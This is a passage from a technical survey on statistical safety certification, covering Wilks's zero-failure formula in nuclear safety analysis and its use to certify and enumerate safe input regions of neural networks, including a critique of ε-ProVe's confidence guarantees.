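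Two years later, Wallis (2006), in *Evaluating the probability that the outputs of a computer code*, considered an analyst who only wants to know how often the code's outputs will meet criteria that the regulator has fixed in advance. Each run either meets all the criteria or does not, so the confidence does not depend on how many there are. This is the zero-failure test, which takes 59 runs. Wallis argued that Wald's approach solves a different problem and suits this one only when there is a single criterion.

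The three positions answer different questions, so their run counts do not contradict one another.

| What the analyst claims, at 95% confidence | One output | Two outputs | Three outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of runs meet every limit fixed in advance | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Each computed limit is above its own output's 95th percentile | 59 | 59 to 72 | 59 to 80 |
| At least 95% of runs lie below all the computed limits at once | 59 | 93 | 124 |

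Wallis's argument is hard to fault for licensing, where the rules set the limits. Analysts who also want to report how hot and how oxidised the cladding might get need one of the other two rows of the table.

Shockling tested the middle claim on a database of 2,725 simulated accidents, treating the database as the whole population so that the true percentiles were known. Temperature and oxidation were strongly correlated (0.72). In 10,000 repeated analyses of 59 runs each, the highest temperature and the highest oxidation were both above their 95th percentiles 92% of the time. With 124 runs, Wald's count allows the second-highest value of each output to be used, and these values were both above their 95th percentiles 98% of the time. Wald's method thus gave more protection than the separate criteria required.

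### A steadier limit

Analysts with a single output can use extra runs to set the limit at the second-highest temperature (93 runs) or the third-highest (124). In the database Shockling used to measure the benefit of the extra runs, the true 95th percentile was 1,771 °F.

| Runs | Value used as the limit | Average limit (°F) | Standard deviation (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | highest | 1,921 | 101 |
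| 124 | third-highest | 1,859 | 62 |
| 181 | fifth-highest | 1,839 | 46 |

At every sample size, about 5% of the limits were below the true percentile, as expected from the formula, but the shortfall was smaller with more runs. The average excess over the true percentile also fell, from 150 °F to about 70 °F. Operators prefer the larger sample because an inflated limit can restrict how the plant runs, and regulators prefer it because the limits that are too low miss by less. Adding runs still raised the limit in over 10% of the analyses, generally because the first 59 runs had happened to give a low one.

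The choice of rank is also a main subject of *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, a 2019 paper by Nathan Porter of Sandia National Laboratories. Porter wrote it for engineers who use computational tools, and researchers working on neural networks cite it for the formula. He derives the formula, verifies it analytically and statistically, and discusses when an analyst might need a higher-order limit, which is set at the second-highest value or a lower one. Porter attributes the method's popularity in the nuclear industry to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

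More runs give a steadier limit but leave less margin, on average, for errors in the code itself. Shockling added errors to the database temperatures to imitate an imperfect code. Random errors with a standard deviation of 80 °F spread the results out and raised the average 59-run limit by 31 °F, so the confidence rose slightly, to 97%. When the code ran consistently 80 °F too hot, with smaller random errors, the confidence rose above 99%. Shockling concluded that the guarantee extends to the real plant if the code errs only by predicting temperatures that are too high. A code that ran 70 °F too cool would cancel the whole average margin of the 181-run limit, but less than half that of the 59-run limit.

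### Running the set again

Pál and Makai criticized the 95/95 practice. In *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (2005), they called for a larger safety margin, and in 2013 they ran a trial using random numbers in place of the code's output. The numbers came from a skewed distribution whose true 95th percentile was 27.7. The highest of the first 59 numbers, which served as the limit, was about 45. They then drew 1,000 more sets of 59. The limits ranged from 22 to 132, and 234 of them were higher than the original.

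The formula worked, with 940 of the 1,000 limits above the true percentile, close to the 952 expected. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, nevertheless considered the method unfit for safety decisions because it is not repeatable. They stressed that a second set of runs has a 50% chance of giving a higher limit than the first, but acknowledged that this is true of any continuous quantity computed from two random samples, however precise. The spread of the limits is the stronger objection, since two engineers could follow the procedure correctly and report 22 and 132 for the same reactor.

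Pál and Makai proposed a "sign test" instead, in which the analyst counts the runs that exceed any of the fixed limits and calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound. This handles several outputs easily, for the reason Wallis gave. The result still depends on luck, because with a single output and no failures allowed, the test accepts the same sets of 59 runs as the tolerance limit. Their table of acceptable results should also be used with care, because they calculated it with a normal approximation. It allows two failures in 110 runs, when the exact calculation requires 124 runs, and this lowers the exact confidence to 92%.

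The spread becomes dangerous when an analyst can choose which result to report. A single set of 59 gives a limit below the true 95th percentile 4.8% of the time. If an analyst runs two sets and reports the lower limit, this rises to 9.5%. With the lowest of five sets it is 22%, and with the lowest of 14 it is slightly more than half. Each set would look like a proper 95/95 analysis to a reviewer who saw it alone. An analyst might do this without intending to cheat, by rerunning the set because the first result looked implausibly high. The same arithmetic applies to developers who retrain a model until it passes a test.

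An analyst who has already made a second set can still use it by pooling the runs. With 118 runs in all, the second-highest temperature is a valid limit, with 98% confidence that it covers 95% of the population. About half the time, this equals the lower of the two sets' maxima. The rest of the time, the two highest temperatures are in the same set, and picking the set with the lower maximum discards both. Always picking the lower maximum therefore reduces the confidence from 98% to 90.5%. To prevent such selection, the analyst can fix the number of runs and the random seed before the first run, and report every set.

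## Certifying one region of a network's inputs

To certify a box of a network's inputs, a tester follows much the same procedure as the nuclear engineers and settles every detail before the first run.

### The procedure

1. Write the property as a single number, the margin, which is negative for unsafe inputs and zero or more for safe ones.
2. Fix the box, with one interval for each input.
3. Fix the sampling distribution.
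4. Choose the covered fraction R and the confidence 1 − δ.
5. Compute the sample size, n ≥ ln δ / ln R.
6. Draw n fresh inputs and run the network on each.
7. Accept the box only if no margin is negative.

For the delivery robot, the margin is the braking force minus 0.8. For an image classifier, it is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. If a model must meet several requirements at once, the tester can use the smallest of their margins, and n stays the same.

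A careless choice of property can let a useless model pass. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) describe a test for controllers that a supplier delivers as sealed programs. Such a controller could avoid every safety violation by ending each run immediately, so they count a run as a failure if it exceeds the safety limit or misses its goal. To show at 90% confidence that at most 5% of runs fail, they need 45 runs with no failures. They reset the simulator to a new random state before each run to keep the runs independent.

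In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) work through an example on a toy network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two outputs, y₁ and y₂. The property requires y₁ to be less than y₂, so they add a final node that computes the margin, y₂ − y₁. The input (1, 0) gives a margin of 8 and (0, 1) gives 5, so the estimated range of margins is 5 to 8. Because the lower end of this range is positive, they conclude that the whole input box is safe.

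Two samples are enough to show how the extra node works, but too few to certify much of the box. Even if a tester had drawn both at random, the confidence that at least 95% of the box is safe would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. At 95% confidence, the tester could certify only 22% of the box. Both samples are also corners of the box, which a random draw would almost never hit, and hand-picked points carry no statistical guarantee.

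In their experiments, Marzari and colleagues drew 3,500 points per box. If none of them fails, at least 99.91% of the box is safe, with 95% confidence. Two of the networks passed on the entire region under test, in 0.4 seconds each. One steered a robot, and the other came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The formal verifier VeriNet confirmed that neither region contained unsafe inputs.

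The draws have to be fresh because a network tends to do well on the inputs that developers used to train or select it. *Training Under Challenge* (2026) measured the effect of selection on a statistical bound for how often a fault-finding policy misses failures. The bound held 95.3% of the time when the policy was fixed before the data for the bound were collected, but only 40.5% of the time when the same data were also used to pick the best of 20 policies. A Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates, raised this to 98.1%. In a zero-failure test of 20 candidate networks, the correction raises the sample from 59 inputs to 117. Choosing a network first and then testing it on 59 new inputs often takes less data.

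### Volume and use

Under uniform sampling, R is a share of the box's volume, which can be very different from the share of cases the network will handle safely in use.

Suppose a network fails throughout one pocket of a five-input box, and the pocket spans a fifth of each input's range. The pocket has (1/5)⁵, or 0.032%, of the box's volume, so the chance that 3,500 uniform draws all miss it is (1 − 0.00032)³⁵⁰⁰, about one in three. If they all miss, the tester would correctly report with 95% confidence that at least 99.91% of the box is safe. But if a tenth of real cases fall in the pocket, the network fails 10% of the time in use.

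A sample of 59 real cases would find a failure in the pocket 99.8% of the time. Uniform sampling does even worse as the number of inputs grows. In a box with ten inputs, a pocket that spans a fifth of each input's range takes up a ten-millionth of the volume.

A tester who knows something about how real cases cluster can convert a volume guarantee into a limit on the failure rate in use. If no part of the box is more than c times as common in use as under uniform sampling, that rate is at most c(1 − R). In the example, c is about 312, so the certificate for 99.91% of the volume guarantees only that the failure rate in use is at most about 27%.

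Operational sampling avoids the conversion by drawing from the inputs the network will receive in use, so 1 − R bounds the failure rate directly. These inputs can be hard to get before deployment, when the tester may have only a simulator or records from an older system. Records also tend to come in runs of similar cases. For example, 59 consecutive frames from a robot's camera are nearly identical, so the tester should instead pick frames from 59 separate trips. *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* (Marzari, 2026) states that the sampling guarantee assumes independent draws that represent the true input distribution.

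Tests of image classifiers often use a third kind of sampling, from a perturbation ball. The tester starts with one image and allows each pixel to change by up to a fixed amount, which gives a box with one interval per pixel. A certificate for this box applies to random noise added to that image. The tester must also choose the noise distribution, and this choice can change the result a great deal.

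Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that the distribution of real perturbations is rarely known. They therefore trained a noise generator to make classifiers fail as often as possible within a fixed limit on the change to each pixel. With a limit of 16 of 255 brightness levels for all three kinds of noise, one network kept the correct label on 97.2% of images with uniform noise, 95.3% with bell-curve noise and 76.3% with the learned noise. At a limit of 4 levels, the gap between uniform and learned noise was much smaller, at 99.7% and 96.8%.

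Operational sampling is the right choice for a claim about how often a network fails in use, if the records are good. Uniform sampling is better suited to conditions that nobody has recorded yet, because it samples every part of the box equally.

### An adversary who searches

An attacker searches for failures instead of drawing inputs at random. In a gradient attack, a program calculates how each component of an input affects the margin, shifts every component slightly in the direction that lowers the margin, and repeats this until the margin turns negative. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) argue in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* that sampling inputs may be unsuitable for safety-critical applications, because the failures that attackers look for often occupy a negligible part of the input space.

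In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that their own sampling method has this limitation, because the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are when the adversary is effective. A classifier can perform much worse under attack than under random noise. Wang and colleagues used three gradient steps per image to attack the classifier that kept its label under 97.2% of uniform noise. It kept the correct label on 3.1% of the images it had originally classified correctly, and on none of them under a stronger set of attacks.

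Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, reply that the density of failures matters even in defending against attacks. Randomized smoothing, one such defence, runs a network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. It works when failures are rare around the input, even if one of them is very close. Baluta and colleagues also found that the largest perturbation at which failures stay rare correlates strongly with the perturbation size that leading attacks need to succeed. This is a good reason to use sampling to compare networks, but it does not show that any particular input is safe from an attacker.

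Where attacks are likely, the tester can run a gradient attack on the box in addition to drawing the random sample. A single failure shows that the box is not entirely safe, although at least 95% of it may still be. The attack's inputs do not count toward n, because they are not drawn from the sampling distribution. If the attack finds no failures, that does not prove there are none. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) make this point about attack methods in general in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*.

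Only a proof can rule out every failure. Ruan and colleagues obtain one from a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. Suppose a network has one input, and its margins at two points a distance d apart are w₁ and w₂. Between those points, the margin cannot fall below

(w₁ + w₂ − K·d)/2.

With margins of 0.05 and 0.03, a distance of 0.1 and K = 0.5, the lowest possible margin is 0.015, so the whole interval is safe. The algorithm keeps adding points where this lower limit is smallest, until the limit is close enough to the true minimum.

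The computation needed for such proofs can grow quickly with the number of inputs. A grid with ten points per input has 100,000 points for five inputs and ten billion for ten. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that a grid fine enough for a full certificate may need a very large number of samples, and offers a probabilistic certificate from random samples as an alternative.

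If a system rounds its inputs to a coarse enough grid, a computer can check the network at every grid point. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes this approach for aviation, where the European regulator asks applicants for quantifiable bounds on how well a network generalizes beyond its training data. A lookup table stores corrections for the grid points where the network is wrong, so no grid point remains unsafe. The guarantee applies only to the rounded inputs.

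Cardelli and colleagues combine sampling and proof differently, for Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are random. They draw a set of weights, which gives an ordinary network, and run a formal verifier on the whole region of inputs. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of the probability that the region contains any failure. The estimate does not depend on an attacker's skill in finding failures, but every draw requires a full verification.

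### When inputs change after the test

A certificate applies to one network and one sampling distribution. If developers change the weights, they need a new test. If the input distribution changes, the certificate still holds for the old one, and the tester has to work out what it implies for the new one.

Suppose an operational test has shown that at most 5% of cases are unsafe, and then 3% of the cases are replaced by others. In the worst case, all the replacements are unsafe and the failure rate rises to 8%. If instead some kinds of case become up to twice as common, the failure rate can rise to 10%. The tester has to know how large the change is to use either calculation. New inputs may also lie outside the box, where the test provided no evidence.

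GS and colleagues try to anticipate such changes. They add random noise to the controller's observations and actions, and repeat the test at many combinations of noise levels. They certify the controller for the combinations where the upper bound on its failure rate is below the acceptable level. The chosen confidence, such as 90%, applies to each combination separately, so a map of many combinations could easily contain an error. The noise also represents only some of the possible changes, so a controller that tolerates a noisy sensor may still fail when it encounters a new kind of obstacle.

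An attack can be seen as an extreme change of distribution, made by someone who has studied the network. Wang and colleagues prove that if the perturbations may follow any distribution, the worst case is the same as under a perfect attack, because all the probability can fall on a single failing input.

### What other statistical methods cost

Many statistical verifiers use Hoeffding or Chernoff bounds, which limit how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average. In the form that Cardelli and colleagues give, the sample size is

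n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²),

where θ is the largest acceptable error and γ is the chance of exceeding it. If the tester only needs an upper bound on the unsafe share, the 2 inside the logarithm becomes a 1. The table compares these sample sizes with those of the zero-failure test at 95% confidence. The Hoeffding column assumes that the tester sees no failures.

| Unsafe share to rule out, or error θ | Zero-failure test | Hoeffding, upper bound only | Chernoff, error in both directions |
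|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 600 | 738 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 | 18,445 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,497,867 | 1,844,440 |

The second row is five times as demanding as the first, and each later row is ten times as demanding as the one before. The zero-failure sample size grows in about the same proportion, but the other two grow with the square of that proportion. They must be large enough for an unsafe share near one half, where sample averages vary most, even when the true share is close to zero. Cardelli and colleagues reduce the number of samples by using Massart bounds, which are tighter for shares near 0 or 1, and by stopping as soon as they have enough evidence.

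Hoeffding's bound is still useful for quantities that are not simply pass or fail. GS and colleagues use it for a controller's average reward. With 45 runs and 90% confidence, the guaranteed average is the observed average minus 16% of the reward's possible range.

The zero-failure test needs few runs partly because it is used for an easier question than the one Baluta and colleagues consider. They want to tell whether the unsafe share is below 10% or above 10.1%, with 99% confidence. Applying a Chernoff bound directly would take over 55 million runs, or more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor for a large image network. Their tool, PROVERO, reduces the number of runs by varying the precision of its comparisons as it goes. A zero-failure test needs only 44 runs to show that the share is below 10%, but a network with an unsafe share of 9% would fail it 98% of the time.

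Fitting a safety argument to the same data also adds to the cost. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) fits a function with m adjustable parameters to samples of a system's behaviour. The aim is to show that from most states, the system's next step is very likely to be safe. The required sample size is

n ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + m + 1) / (α₁α₂),

where α₁ is the share of states that the guarantee may leave out and α₂ is the acceptable chance of an unsafe step from the others. If both are 5%, δ is 5% and m is 20, the method needs 19,197 samples. A tester who checks a finished network on fresh inputs has no parameters to fit.

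Any method that samples the box directly has difficulty finding very rare failures. Webb and colleagues studied a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already determined whether it could violate each of 500 properties, and it could violate 172. For eight of the 172, ten billion uniform draws per property found no violation. By the zero-failure formula, this result shows at 95% confidence that the unsafe share is at most three in ten billion, but it cannot rule out violations.

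Their own method, an adaptation of multi-level splitting, found violations for all 172. It draws 10,000 inputs, keeps the tenth closest to failing, and replaces the rest with copies of these. It then moves each copy at random, rejecting any move to an input further from failure than the current cut-off, and repeats the selection. If six rounds each keep a tenth before the inputs start to fail, the estimated failure probability is one in a million. A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for the ten billion draws. However, the copies start out dependent on one another and the random moves may not make them fully independent, so the result is an estimate without the exact confidence of a zero-failure test.

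## Searching for all the safe regions of a network

A zero-failure test accepts or rejects a whole box. If the delivery robot brakes too weakly in one corner of its box, the test will probably reject the box, although most of it may be safe. A formal verifier that finds a violation has a similar limitation, because one counterexample does not show whether the network fails in a tiny region or across half the box. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to list every safe part of a box, and one of these methods uses Wilks's formula.

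### Counting and enumerating

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, asked how many inputs in a box violate a property. They rounded the inputs to make this number finite. In their example, a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, so rounding to two decimal places gives 10,201 possible pairs of values. The network violates the property on 8,951 of them, or 87.7%. A developer can use these percentages to rank two networks that a verifier has only labelled unsafe.

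Their exact method uses a formal verifier to check whether the box contains any unsafe inputs and whether it contains any safe ones. If it contains both, the program halves the box and repeats the checks on each half. Otherwise, the box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe and needs no further splitting. At the end, the program adds up the unsafe boxes.

In their later paper, which used 3,500 points per box, Marzari and colleagues set out to find the boxes themselves, a task they called AllDNN-Verification. Others call it bounding the network's preimage, and *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) uses the two names interchangeably.

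Counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"). Problems in the class NP ask whether a solution exists, and those in #P ask how many there are. A standard example is 3-SAT, in which a logical formula combines true-or-false variables in clauses of three, and a solution is a choice of values that makes every clause true. For any such formula, one can build a network and a property so that each solution corresponds to exactly one unsafe input, so counting the unsafe inputs also counts the solutions. Enumerating the unsafe regions is at least as hard as counting, because adding up the sizes of the regions gives the total. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for such problems, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

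This hardness applies to exact answers. A million random inputs are enough to estimate the unsafe share of any box to within about 0.1 percentage points, and on a small network this takes less than a second. But the estimate does not show where the unsafe inputs are, and a robot needs their locations to avoid them.

### How ε-ProVe works

Marzari and colleagues named their enumeration method ε-ProVe. It keeps the repeated halving but replaces the verifier's two answers with a random sample:

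1. Draw n fresh inputs at random from the box and compute the margin of each.
2. If no margin is negative, add the box to the safe list.
3. If every margin is negative, add the box to the unsafe list.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in two and test each part in the same way.
5. Stop cutting when a box reaches the smallest allowed size, with sides of length ε, and leave it undecided.

Suppose the delivery robot brakes too weakly whenever the obstacle is less than 1.25 metres away and the speed is above 1.25 metres per second. The sample from the whole box contains both safe and unsafe inputs, so the program cuts the distance range at 1.5 metres. All the inputs drawn from the far half are safe, so the program puts that half on the safe list. The sample from the near half is mixed, so the program cuts that half's speed range at 1.25 metres per second and puts the slow part on the safe list. It cuts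 the fast part at 1.25 metres, then puts the farther piece on the safe list and the nearer piece on the unsafe list. After seven tests, the safe list has three boxes that make up 87.5% of the original box.

The search leaves no area undecided only because the unsafe patch is a rectangle whose edges coincide with the cuts. A slanted boundary always passes through the middle of some boxes, and the program keeps splitting those boxes until they reach the size limit. With two inputs and 18 halvings, each side of the domain is divided into 512 parts. A straight boundary then crosses at most about 1,000 of the 262,144 smallest boxes, so the undecided strip takes up less than 0.4% of the area. With more inputs, the same number of cuts leaves a coarser grid and a thicker strip.

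The program can cut a box somewhere other than the middle. Marzari and colleagues compared five rules for choosing the cut and preferred one that picks the input and position that best separate the safe samples from the unsafe ones. On one aircraft network, this rule produced 2,462 safe boxes covering 97.5% of the domain in 27 seconds. Another rule, which cut a randomly chosen input at the mean of the safe samples, produced 31,515 boxes covering only 78% of the domain in five minutes.

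### Which tests count

The main theorem about ε-ProVe states that, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a share 1 − R of every box on the safe list is unsafe. This is a simultaneous guarantee: it is false if even one box breaks the limit. Suppose there are m boxes, and each has an independent chance R^n of being wrong. The chance that all of them are right is (1 − R^n)^m. Setting this to at least 1 − δ and solving for n gives the theorem's sample size,

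n ≥ log_R(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)).

At R = 99.5% and 99.9% confidence, one box requires 1,379 samples and 10,000 boxes require 3,216 each. The increase is modest because n grows only with the logarithm of m. Marzari and colleagues drew 3,500 samples per box, which is enough in both cases.

The theorem takes m to be at least the number of boxes on the longer of the two lists, which is too few. R^n limits the chance that a bad box passes when the program tests it, so every test of a bad box is an opportunity for error, including the tests that ended in a cut. The safe list contains only boxes that passed, so its length leaves out the tests that boxes failed.

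This can go badly wrong, for example on an artificial network whose unsafe inputs form extremely thin stripes, spread so evenly that every box of every size is just over 0.5% unsafe. No box should then be on the safe list. For m = 32, the formula gives 2,070 samples, and a bad box passes a test of that size about once in 32,000 times. A search that goes 18 cuts deep makes about 524,000 tests on this network, so it will accept about 16 boxes. That is fewer than 32, as the theorem requires, so there should be 99.9% confidence that all 16 are within the 0.5% limit, but all of them exceed it.

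The correct count is the number of tests, because the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the chances of each (the union bound). If the program makes T tests, the chance that it accepts any bad box is therefore at most T·R^n. This bound holds even though earlier results determine which boxes the program tests later, as long as it draws fresh inputs for every test, because R^n then limits the chance of a false pass for whichever box the search has reached. The bound would fail if the program reused the samples from the larger box to save time, because the program chose the cut to gather the safe samples on one side.

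Marzari and colleagues allowed 18 successive cuts, which can produce 262,144 smallest boxes. With 3,500 samples and one test for each of these boxes, the union bound on the error is 0.63% rather than 0.1%. Restoring 0.1% takes 3,868 samples. A complete search also tests all the larger boxes, for a total of 524,287 tests. The bound is then 1.3%, and restoring 0.1% takes 4,006 samples. The paper suggests the number of smallest boxes as one possible choice of m, which comes close to repairing the guarantee. Its other suggestion, to guess m and double the guess until it exceeds the number of boxes returned, fails on the striped network. Marzari's 2026 thesis repeats the theorem unchanged.

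Two remedies require little computation. The tester can set a maximum number of tests before the search starts. With 3,500 samples, the error stays below 0.1% for up to about 41,600 tests. Alternatively, the tester can finish the search, draw new samples from every box on the safe list, and delete any box that fails. The list is fixed before the new samples are drawn, so m can be its length. A list of 2,462 boxes requires 2,936 new samples per box, or about 7 million runs of a small network.

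The flaw has probably made little difference in practice. For one two-input network, Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had accepted. They found no unsafe inputs in 250 of them, and the other two were 0.031% and 0.049% unsafe. The limit was 0.5%, which the paper mistakenly gives as 0.05%. Small errors like these are to be expected, because a box that is 0.049% unsafe passes a test of 3,500 samples 18% of the time. A box that is 0.5% unsafe passes about once in 42 million tries.

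### How much of the safe set the search finds

An empty list would satisfy the safety guarantee, so the theorem also has a coverage guarantee about the recovered share, the part of the true safe set that the returned boxes include. Suppose that the safe set can be divided into boxes with sides at least k times as long as ε, where k is 3 or more. Then, with d inputs, the theorem puts the recovered share at no less than

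((k − 2)/k)^d.

The program can miss part of a true safe box because its cuts follow a grid with spacing ε, and the box may not line up with that grid. A box that is k grid steps long in each dimension can lose up to one step at each end, which leaves at least k − 2. For k = 10, the guaranteed share of the box's volume is 64% with two inputs and 33% with five.

The proof also requires R to be greater than 1 − ε^d, on a domain whose sides all have length 1. This condition prevents the program from discarding a small safe box inside a large unsafe one. If the safe box takes up less than 1 − R of the large box, all n samples can easily miss it, and the whole large box goes on the unsafe list. Under the condition, even the smallest box takes up more than 1 − R of the entire domain.

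Few searches can meet this condition. At R = 99.5%, ε^d must exceed 0.005. But k must be at least 3, and a box with sides of 3ε must fit inside the domain, so ε can be at most one third. The largest possible ε^d is therefore (1/3)⁴ = 0.012 with four inputs, but only (1/3)⁵ = 0.004 with five. So at this R, the coverage guarantee does not apply to any network with five or more inputs, including the aircraft networks (five inputs) and the navigation networks (22 inputs) on which Marzari and colleagues tested the method.

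It does not apply to the two-input experiments either. Eighteen halvings leave boxes that each cover about four millionths of the domain, so R would have to exceed 99.9996%. With R that high, the formula for 10,000 regions would require more than four million samples per box instead of 3,500. The shares recovered in the experiments are therefore observations about particular networks.

A tester can still obtain a guarantee more simply after the search. At least a fraction R of the volume on the safe list is safe, which gives a lower bound on the safe volume the search found. A separate random sample from the whole domain gives an upper bound on the total safe volume. In one of the navigation experiments, the safe list covered 64.72% of the domain, so at least 64.40% of the domain was both safe and on the list. In a sample of a million inputs, 67.59% were safe, and the Clopper–Pearson bound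 puts the true share below 67.74% at 99.9% confidence. The search therefore found at least 95% of the safe set, with confidence above 98% even if it made all 524,287 possible tests.

Formal bounds can remove the statistical uncertainty. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes a search that uses CROWN, a tool that calculates guaranteed ranges for a network's outputs. The search labels a region safe or unsafe only when these ranges prove it. It stops when the probability of the undecided part falls below a chosen level, and the true safe probability is certain to lie within the remaining interval.

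### Results on three kinds of network

The most widely used test networks in this field come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The system has 45 small networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 nodes. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no action needed) and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The property tested in most of these experiments, known as φ₂, requires that "clear of conflict" not have the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The system follows the advice with the lowest score, so the highest score marks the worst option.

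The navigation networks steer a robot without a map, using 22 inputs to choose among five actions. The property forbids a particular action in a potentially dangerous situation, such as when an obstacle is in front of the robot. The two-input networks are artificial examples small enough for exact counting.

| Network | Inputs | Boxes on the safe list | Share of domain on the list | True or estimated safe share | Search time |
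|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network 20 | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% (exact) | 0.4 s |
| Small network 68 | 2 | 252 | 31.07% | 31.72% (exact) | 0.3 s |
| Navigation 1 | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% (sampled) | 60.6 s |
| Navigation 3 | 22 | 845 | 52.95% | 55.93% (sampled) | 75.5 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% (sampled) | 26.9 s |
| ACAS Xu 4.3 | 5 | 2,395 | 97.38% | 98.57% (exact) | 18.9 s |

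The sampled figures are Monte Carlo estimates, each based on a million random inputs. Each listed share is between 95% and 99% of the true or estimated one. The exact counts for the two small networks each took three to four hours. For ACAS Xu 4.3, the original exact method had not finished after 24 hours. The exact figure in the table comes from a faster version in Marzari's thesis, which used a graphics processor and took 8 hours and 46 minutes.

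The navigation results are surprisingly good, since 18 cuts are not enough to divide each of the 22 inputs even once, so every box on those lists spans the full range of at least four inputs. The search presumably succeeds because only a few inputs, such as the distance readings in one direction, determine whether the action is safe. A property that depended on all 22 inputs would probably leave much more of the domain undecided.

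The lists are also hard to read. On small network 68, one accepted box covers 7.7% of the domain and another covers less than a ten-millionth of it. Marzari acknowledges in the thesis that in complex cases the search can return so many fragments that it runs out of memory, and that the fragments are impractical for explaining a network or planning a safe recovery. Later work with random forests therefore aims to return fewer, larger boxes.

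### What the regions are for

The counting paper by Marzari and colleagues lists several uses for knowing where a network fails. Researchers have since tried two of them: adding the unsafe inputs to the training data, and building a shield, a separate program that replaces dangerous actions while the robot is running.

In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) built a shield for robots that had learned to navigate by trial and error. They recorded the situations that led to collisions in training and used ε-ProVe to enumerate the unsafe regions around each one. From these regions they constructed a control barrier function, which is positive or zero wherever the robot is safe. When the network's command would drive the function below zero, the controller changes the speed or turn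 as little as possible. On a real wheeled robot, the shield reduced the collision rate from 24.9% to zero and raised the success rate from 72.7% to 100%, on average over ten trajectories. Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence by themselves, since they establish at 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below 26%.

The shield treats everything outside the enumerated unsafe regions as safe. The search must therefore miss no unsafe region, and the theorem's coverage guarantee would have to ensure this. The design is cautious only if it counts undecided boxes as unsafe.

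A shield that acts everywhere outside the listed safe regions avoids this problem, because it covers anything the search misses. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) use ε-ProVe this way in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*. Their robots follow spoken-style instructions using a large pretrained network that is too big to verify. This network passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 nodes. The small network also receives readings from safety sensors, and it chooses the action. ε-ProVe enumerates the safe regions of the small network alone, for every list of numbers the large one could send, so the result holds even if the large network misinterprets an instruction.

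In simulation, the safe list covered 99.4% of the input domain for a simple two-dimensional task, between 79% and 91% for indoor navigation, and 82.7% for outdoor navigation. The searches took from 23 seconds to 55 minutes. With the shield active outside the listed regions, the robots committed no safety violations in the tests, and the shield replaced at most 1.13% of actions. But it lowered one indoor controller's success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%. Corsi and colleagues also prove a limit on violations in use, converting from volume to use in the same way as for a single box.

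The stated confidence in these searches is too high. Corsi and colleagues drew 3,500 samples per box, allowed 20 successive cuts, and aimed for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the listed volume was unsafe. A complete search of that depth requires about 2.1 million tests, and the union bound then guarantees only 95% confidence. To reach 99.99%, they would need either 4,742 samples per box or a limit of about 4,100 tests.

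The discrepancy is much larger for their physical robot. To save time, they drew only 100 samples per box and stated a confidence of 97.6% for the same 0.5% limit. But a network that was just over 0.5% unsafe throughout would pass the first test, on the whole domain, about 60% of the time. By Wilks's formula, 100 safe samples from one box give 97.6% confidence only that at most 3.7% of it is unsafe, before any allowance for repeated tests. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, and collided in 27.8% of runs without it. These runs are direct evidence that the shield helped, regardless of the enumeration's confidence level. The 18 shielded runs are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 15%.

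Retraining relies less on the statistics. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to mark the states from which a robot can stay safe indefinitely. The network makes a mistake if it marks an unsafe state, or a state from which the robot's next step leaves the marked set. Earlier methods looked for such mistakes with gradient attacks, which search only near their starting points. When an attack found nothing, the program started a slow formal verifier, which often found a mistake elsewhere, and the network then needed more training.

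Clement and colleagues instead use a set of randomized decision trees to enumerate regions that probably contain mistakes, and draw training examples from all of these regions. They check each example exactly before using it, so a badly drawn region only wastes time. When the search stops finding mistakes, a formal verifier tries to prove that none remain, and the final guarantee depends on that proof alone. The method made certification faster on every benchmark and generally produced larger certified regions. On a physical model racing car, a shield based on the verified network prevented all violations on a circuit new to the car.

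## Learning compact safe regions from samples

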